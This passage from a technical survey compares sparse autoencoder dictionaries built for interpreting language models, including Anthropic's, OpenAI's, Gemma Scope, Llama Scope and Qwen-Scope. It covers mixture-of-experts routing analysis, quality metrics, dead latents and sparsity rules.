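The Qwen team did not use its mixture-of-experts dictionaries to study the experts, but other researchers have used their own dictionaries to try to settle whether each expert specialises. Earlier studies, which counted how often the router picks each expert on text from different fields, disagreed on whether experts specialise by subject or respond to surface properties such as particular tokens. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) had already trained an SAE on DeepSeek-R1, another mixture-of-experts model, to look for patterns of meaning behind the routing.

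Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, offer a more precise method. At ByteDance, they trained dictionaries of about a million latents on the output of the expert block at three layers of Qwen3 30B. Each of these layers has 128 experts, and the router picks eight per token. The block's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs u_j, each multiplied by a weight g_j from the router. A latent's pre-activation is a dot product with that sum plus a constant, so it splits exactly into one part per expert:

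pre-activation = Σ g_j (e · u_j) + b

where e is the latent's row of the encoder. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their outputs have dot products of 1 and 6 with e, and b is −1. Their contributions are 0.6 and 2.4, and the pre-activation is 2. The second expert supplies 80% of the total contribution despite its lower weight, which a count of the router's choices would miss.

At layer 30, the expert with the highest weight received 23% of the router's weight on average, while the expert that contributed most to an active latent supplied 51% of the contributions. The researchers called an expert dominant for a latent if it supplied at least a fifth of the contributions on average. Exactly one expert was dominant for 62% of latents, and two were dominant for another 23%. This threshold is lenient because a latent with one dominant expert may still get most of its activation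 from other experts.

GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 latents for each expert. One expert's latents were mostly about Java and Android, another's about front-end web code, and a third's about geography and weather. These specialties are narrower than "code" or "mathematics", the categories that earlier studies had used. The descriptions are based on text that activates the latents and on the tokens they promote, so they show what an expert contributes to. Removing an expert would test more directly what the model needs it for.

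*RouterInterp* (2026) uses the latents active before a layer to predict which experts the router will choose. Latents predicted this better than token statistics, and better than probes limited to the same number of neurons or principal components. That limit makes the comparison a fair test of which units describe routing most compactly. The comparison is less informative about which method predicts routing best overall, because routers usually score experts with a linear map, so a probe on the full activation should be very hard to beat.

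## How the projects compare in design and reported quality

The table lists seven of the projects as their developers described them, with L0 after the activation rule. Where a developer gave no figure and outsiders later measured one, it uses theirs. It leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary, which has 2.1 million latents at one layer, and the sets from EleutherAI and Goodfire.

| Model and date | Sites and layers | Largest width | Rule; L0 | Training data | Dead latents | Main quality figure | Weights |
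|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Residual stream, middle layer | 33.6 million | ReLU with L1; under 300 | Text like the pretraining data, amount undisclosed | 65% | At least 65% of variance explained | Closed |
| GPT-4, June 2024 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | TopK; undisclosed for this width | 40 billion tokens, source undisclosed | 7% | Loss of a model with 10% of the pretraining compute | Closed, but GPT-2 small set open |
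| Gemma 2, July 2024 | Three sites, every layer of 2B and 9B | 1 million | JumpReLU; several per site | 4–16 billion tokens like Gemma 1's pretraining text | 1–15% in outside tests | Loss up 0.11 (2B, layer 12, L0 of 80) | Open |
| Llama 3.1 8B, October 2024 | Three sites and transcoders, every layer | 131,072 | TopK, then JumpReLU; 50 | SlimPajama, public | About 10% as a target | Loss up 0.16 (residual stream, layer 15) | Open |
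| Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 | MLP outputs, all layers in one dictionary | 30 million | JumpReLU with tanh penalty; 235 | 16 billion tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning | Undisclosed | 21.7% of variance unexplained | Closed |
| Gemma 3, December 2025 | Three sites and transcoders, every layer of five sizes | 1 million | JumpReLU; targets of 10 to 150 | Pretraining text, then chats for the chat models | Undisclosed | Curves, no single figure | Open |
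| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, May 2026 | Residual stream, every layer of seven models | 131,072 | TopK; 50 or 100 | In-house pretraining text, amount undisclosed | "Negligible", no figure | None; 21–28% unexplained in an outside test of the 8B | Open |

### Live latents and totals over layers

Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents had about 12 million live ones, while OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million had roughly 15 million. Both companies counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens, but they used different models and texts.

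The L1 recipe alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's dead latents. Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU dictionaries on GPT-4 with settings from Anthropic's April notes, and these had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer. In Anthropic's million-latent dictionary, only 2% of latents were dead. Dead latents seem to become a problem at widths of several million, which few other groups have tried.

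Totals over many layers are also misleading when compared with the size of a single-layer dictionary. Sonnet's 34 million latents all describe one layer, while the similar totals for Gemma Scope (over 30 million), Haiku's dictionary (30 million) and Qwen-Scope (about 37 million) are spread over many. Lieberum and colleagues noted that many of Gemma Scope's latents probably overlap, as expected when each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many layers Haiku has, so its latents per layer can't be calculated. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, where the dictionary covers 17 layers, 10 million latents come to about 590,000 per layer.

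L0 values also need care when compared. Haiku's L0 of 235 is the total across all layers, while Sonnet's, just under 300, is for one layer. Using a Gemma Scope dictionary with an L0 of 80 at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would give 2,080 active latents per token, many of them repeated across layers.

### Why the quality figures cannot be ranked

The quality column mixes several measurements, and no arithmetic converts one into another. Even a shared name can hide different formulas. OpenAI and Google compute variance explained by comparing the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. The Fudan team, in *Llama Scope*, divided by the squared length of the activation itself:

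variance explained = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Suppose the squared length of an activation averages 100, of which 60 comes from the average activation and 40 from variation around it. A reconstruction error of 20 then gives 80% by the Fudan formula (1 − 20/100) and 50% by the other (1 − 20/40). The average activation in the residual stream is often large, so the gap can be substantial.

The projects also count inactive latents differently. The Fudan team aimed for about 10% inactive in Llama Scope, measured over 100,000 tokens, while OpenAI's test uses 10 million. A latent that activates on average once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of staying inactive over 100,000 tokens and almost no chance over 10 million, so Llama Scope's share would probably be lower by OpenAI's test.

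The projects also treated tokens with oversized activation vectors differently, and Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen showed how much such tokens can distort a score. OpenAI rescaled every vector, Google and Fudan left out the marker that opens each text, and the Qwen team dropped the longest vectors from training. Short contexts also distort scores, because the first token in each context is very easy to reconstruct. First tokens made up one in 64 of OpenAI's tokens, but only about one in a thousand in Google's and Fudan's longer contexts.

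The increase in loss measures a dictionary's effect on the model's predictions, but comparing it across projects can mislead because it depends on the model and the text as much as on the dictionary. The Fudan team ran one dictionary on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. At the same L0, it raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the chat model's conversations. The team concluded only that predictions on chat data tolerate errors more easily, not that the dictionary suited the chat model better.

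Reported quality also depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, replacing activations with their reconstructions degraded the model more at later layers, even at the last two, where reconstruction error fell. By this measure, preserving model performance was harder for GPT-4's late-layer dictionary than for Sonnet's middle-layer one.

The projects disagree on which sites are hardest. In Google's tests, the residual stream was the worst site for loss, but Fudan found that residual-stream dictionaries generally did best on sparsity, variance explained and loss. Different variance formulas could explain part of the disagreement, but not the part about loss.

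Finally, at the same L0, a wider dictionary needs more bits to identify the active latents. Identifying one latent out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, and identifying one out of 33.6 million takes 25. This is why Gao and colleagues called comparisons of error across widths unfair.

### What a shared model would allow

Ranking the recipes requires training each one on the same activations, from one layer of one open model, at the same width and over a range of L0 values. OpenAI did this on a small scale with GPT-2 small, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues later did it with Gemma 2 9B. In OpenAI's test, TopK reconstructed activations about as well as Google's Gated design at a width of 32,768 and had the best substituted loss at 131,072.

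The useful measurements on a shared model would be:

- substituted loss plotted against L0, on the same text and with the same rule for oversized vectors
- variance explained, measured against the average activation
- dead latents over the same 10 million tokens
- tests of the latents themselves, such as absorption and single-latent probes, with a control that uses a model with random weights

EleutherAI and Fudan both published residual-stream dictionaries for layers 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, so anyone could compare the two sets on identical text without training new ones. Because their widths and L0 values differ, the test would compare the released dictionaries but not the methods used to train them. The dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 can't be compared this way unless their developers run the test or repeat their training methods on an open model.

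Even when two dictionaries are trained on the same model, the gap between them can depend on the measure. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders on the same 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents. For one prompt, they measured how much of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through latents, without passing through an error term. The cross-layer version scored 0.61 and the per-layer version 0.37. On a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs are mostly explained, they scored 0.80 and 0.78.

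### From one wide dictionary to every layer

Anthropic and OpenAI each began with a very wide dictionary at one layer to find as many concepts as possible. The open suites divided their latents among many smaller dictionaries across layers. With activation vectors of the same dimension and the same number of training steps, training one dictionary of 33.6 million latents takes about as much compute as training 256 dictionaries of 131,072 latents each.

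Google and Fudan both wanted to support circuit analysis, and Fudan's team noted that studying feature splitting requires dictionaries of several widths at one site. The Qwen team wanted developers to be able to analyse and change the model at any layer. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues cited Anthropic's work on Haiku, which had shown the value of following latents across layers. They hoped to study jailbreaks and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

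Narrow dictionaries miss rare concepts, and not every project accepted this to cover more layers. OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary still covered a single layer in 2025, which was enough to look for latents behind a known behaviour.

### From L1 to TopK and JumpReLU

Shrinkage was the main reason for dropping the L1 penalty, and OpenAI also wanted to set L0 directly. TopK and JumpReLU, the two replacements, are closely related. If the encoder has no added constant, TopK is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each token. With k = 2 and pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1, any threshold between 3 and 4 selects the same latents as TopK. With pre-activations of 2, 1 and 0.5, the threshold has to lie between 0.5 and 1. The Fudan team's conversion after training replaces this changing threshold with a fixed one, so whether a latent is active no longer depends on the other latents. Google had a further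 reason to keep JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2: the method that trains the thresholds also allows a direct penalty on how often each latent is active.

The evidence is mixed on whether these changes made latents easier to understand. Fudan had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from ReLU and TopK dictionaries on a five-point scale and found no significant difference. That test used only the 20 passages that activate each latent most strongly, so it couldn't detect an improvement in weak activations. In OpenAI's test on GPT-2 small, which could detect such an improvement, simple token patterns matched over 1.5 times as large a share of a TopK latent's activations as of a ReLU latent's, with only slightly lower precision. TopK probably helps by removing weak, unrelated activations.

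No sparsity method has clearly proved best. Goodfire stayed with L1 in 2024, the Qwen team used TopK in 2026, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that other methods might have worked about as well as the one they chose for Haiku.

### Adding chat data

Anthropic trained its Haiku dictionary partly on chat data, which Templeton and colleagues had left out for Sonnet. It trained the dictionary for the 18-layer model only on pretraining text, to match the data used for the model itself, which had never been fine-tuned.

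In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google suggested fine-tuning their dictionaries on conversations if users needed lower error on chat models, and Google did this a year later in Gemma Scope 2. Starting from the base model's dictionaries made training converge faster and kept sparsity steadier. Goodfire used chat data to improve steering.

The Qwen team did not follow. Even its dictionaries for the instruction-tuned 27B model learned from pretraining text, a choice that *Qwen-Scope* leaves unexplained.

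### Open suites and closed models

Anthropic withheld details of Sonnet, citing safety and competitive reasons. Google's researchers argued that work on proprietary models was hard for others to build on, and released both Gemma suites under a licence that permits reuse with credit. Fudan's researchers hoped that shared dictionaries would give researchers "a common language", and the Qwen team wanted outsiders to find uses it had not thought of.

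The change is mostly in who publishes, rather than in what each company is willing to release. Google and Alibaba published dictionaries for models whose weights were already public, while Anthropic kept Haiku's dictionary private in 2025, as it had Sonnet's. As a result, the widest dictionaries in the open suites have about a million latents, a thirty-second of the width of Anthropic's largest, so outsiders can't test what the extra width adds.
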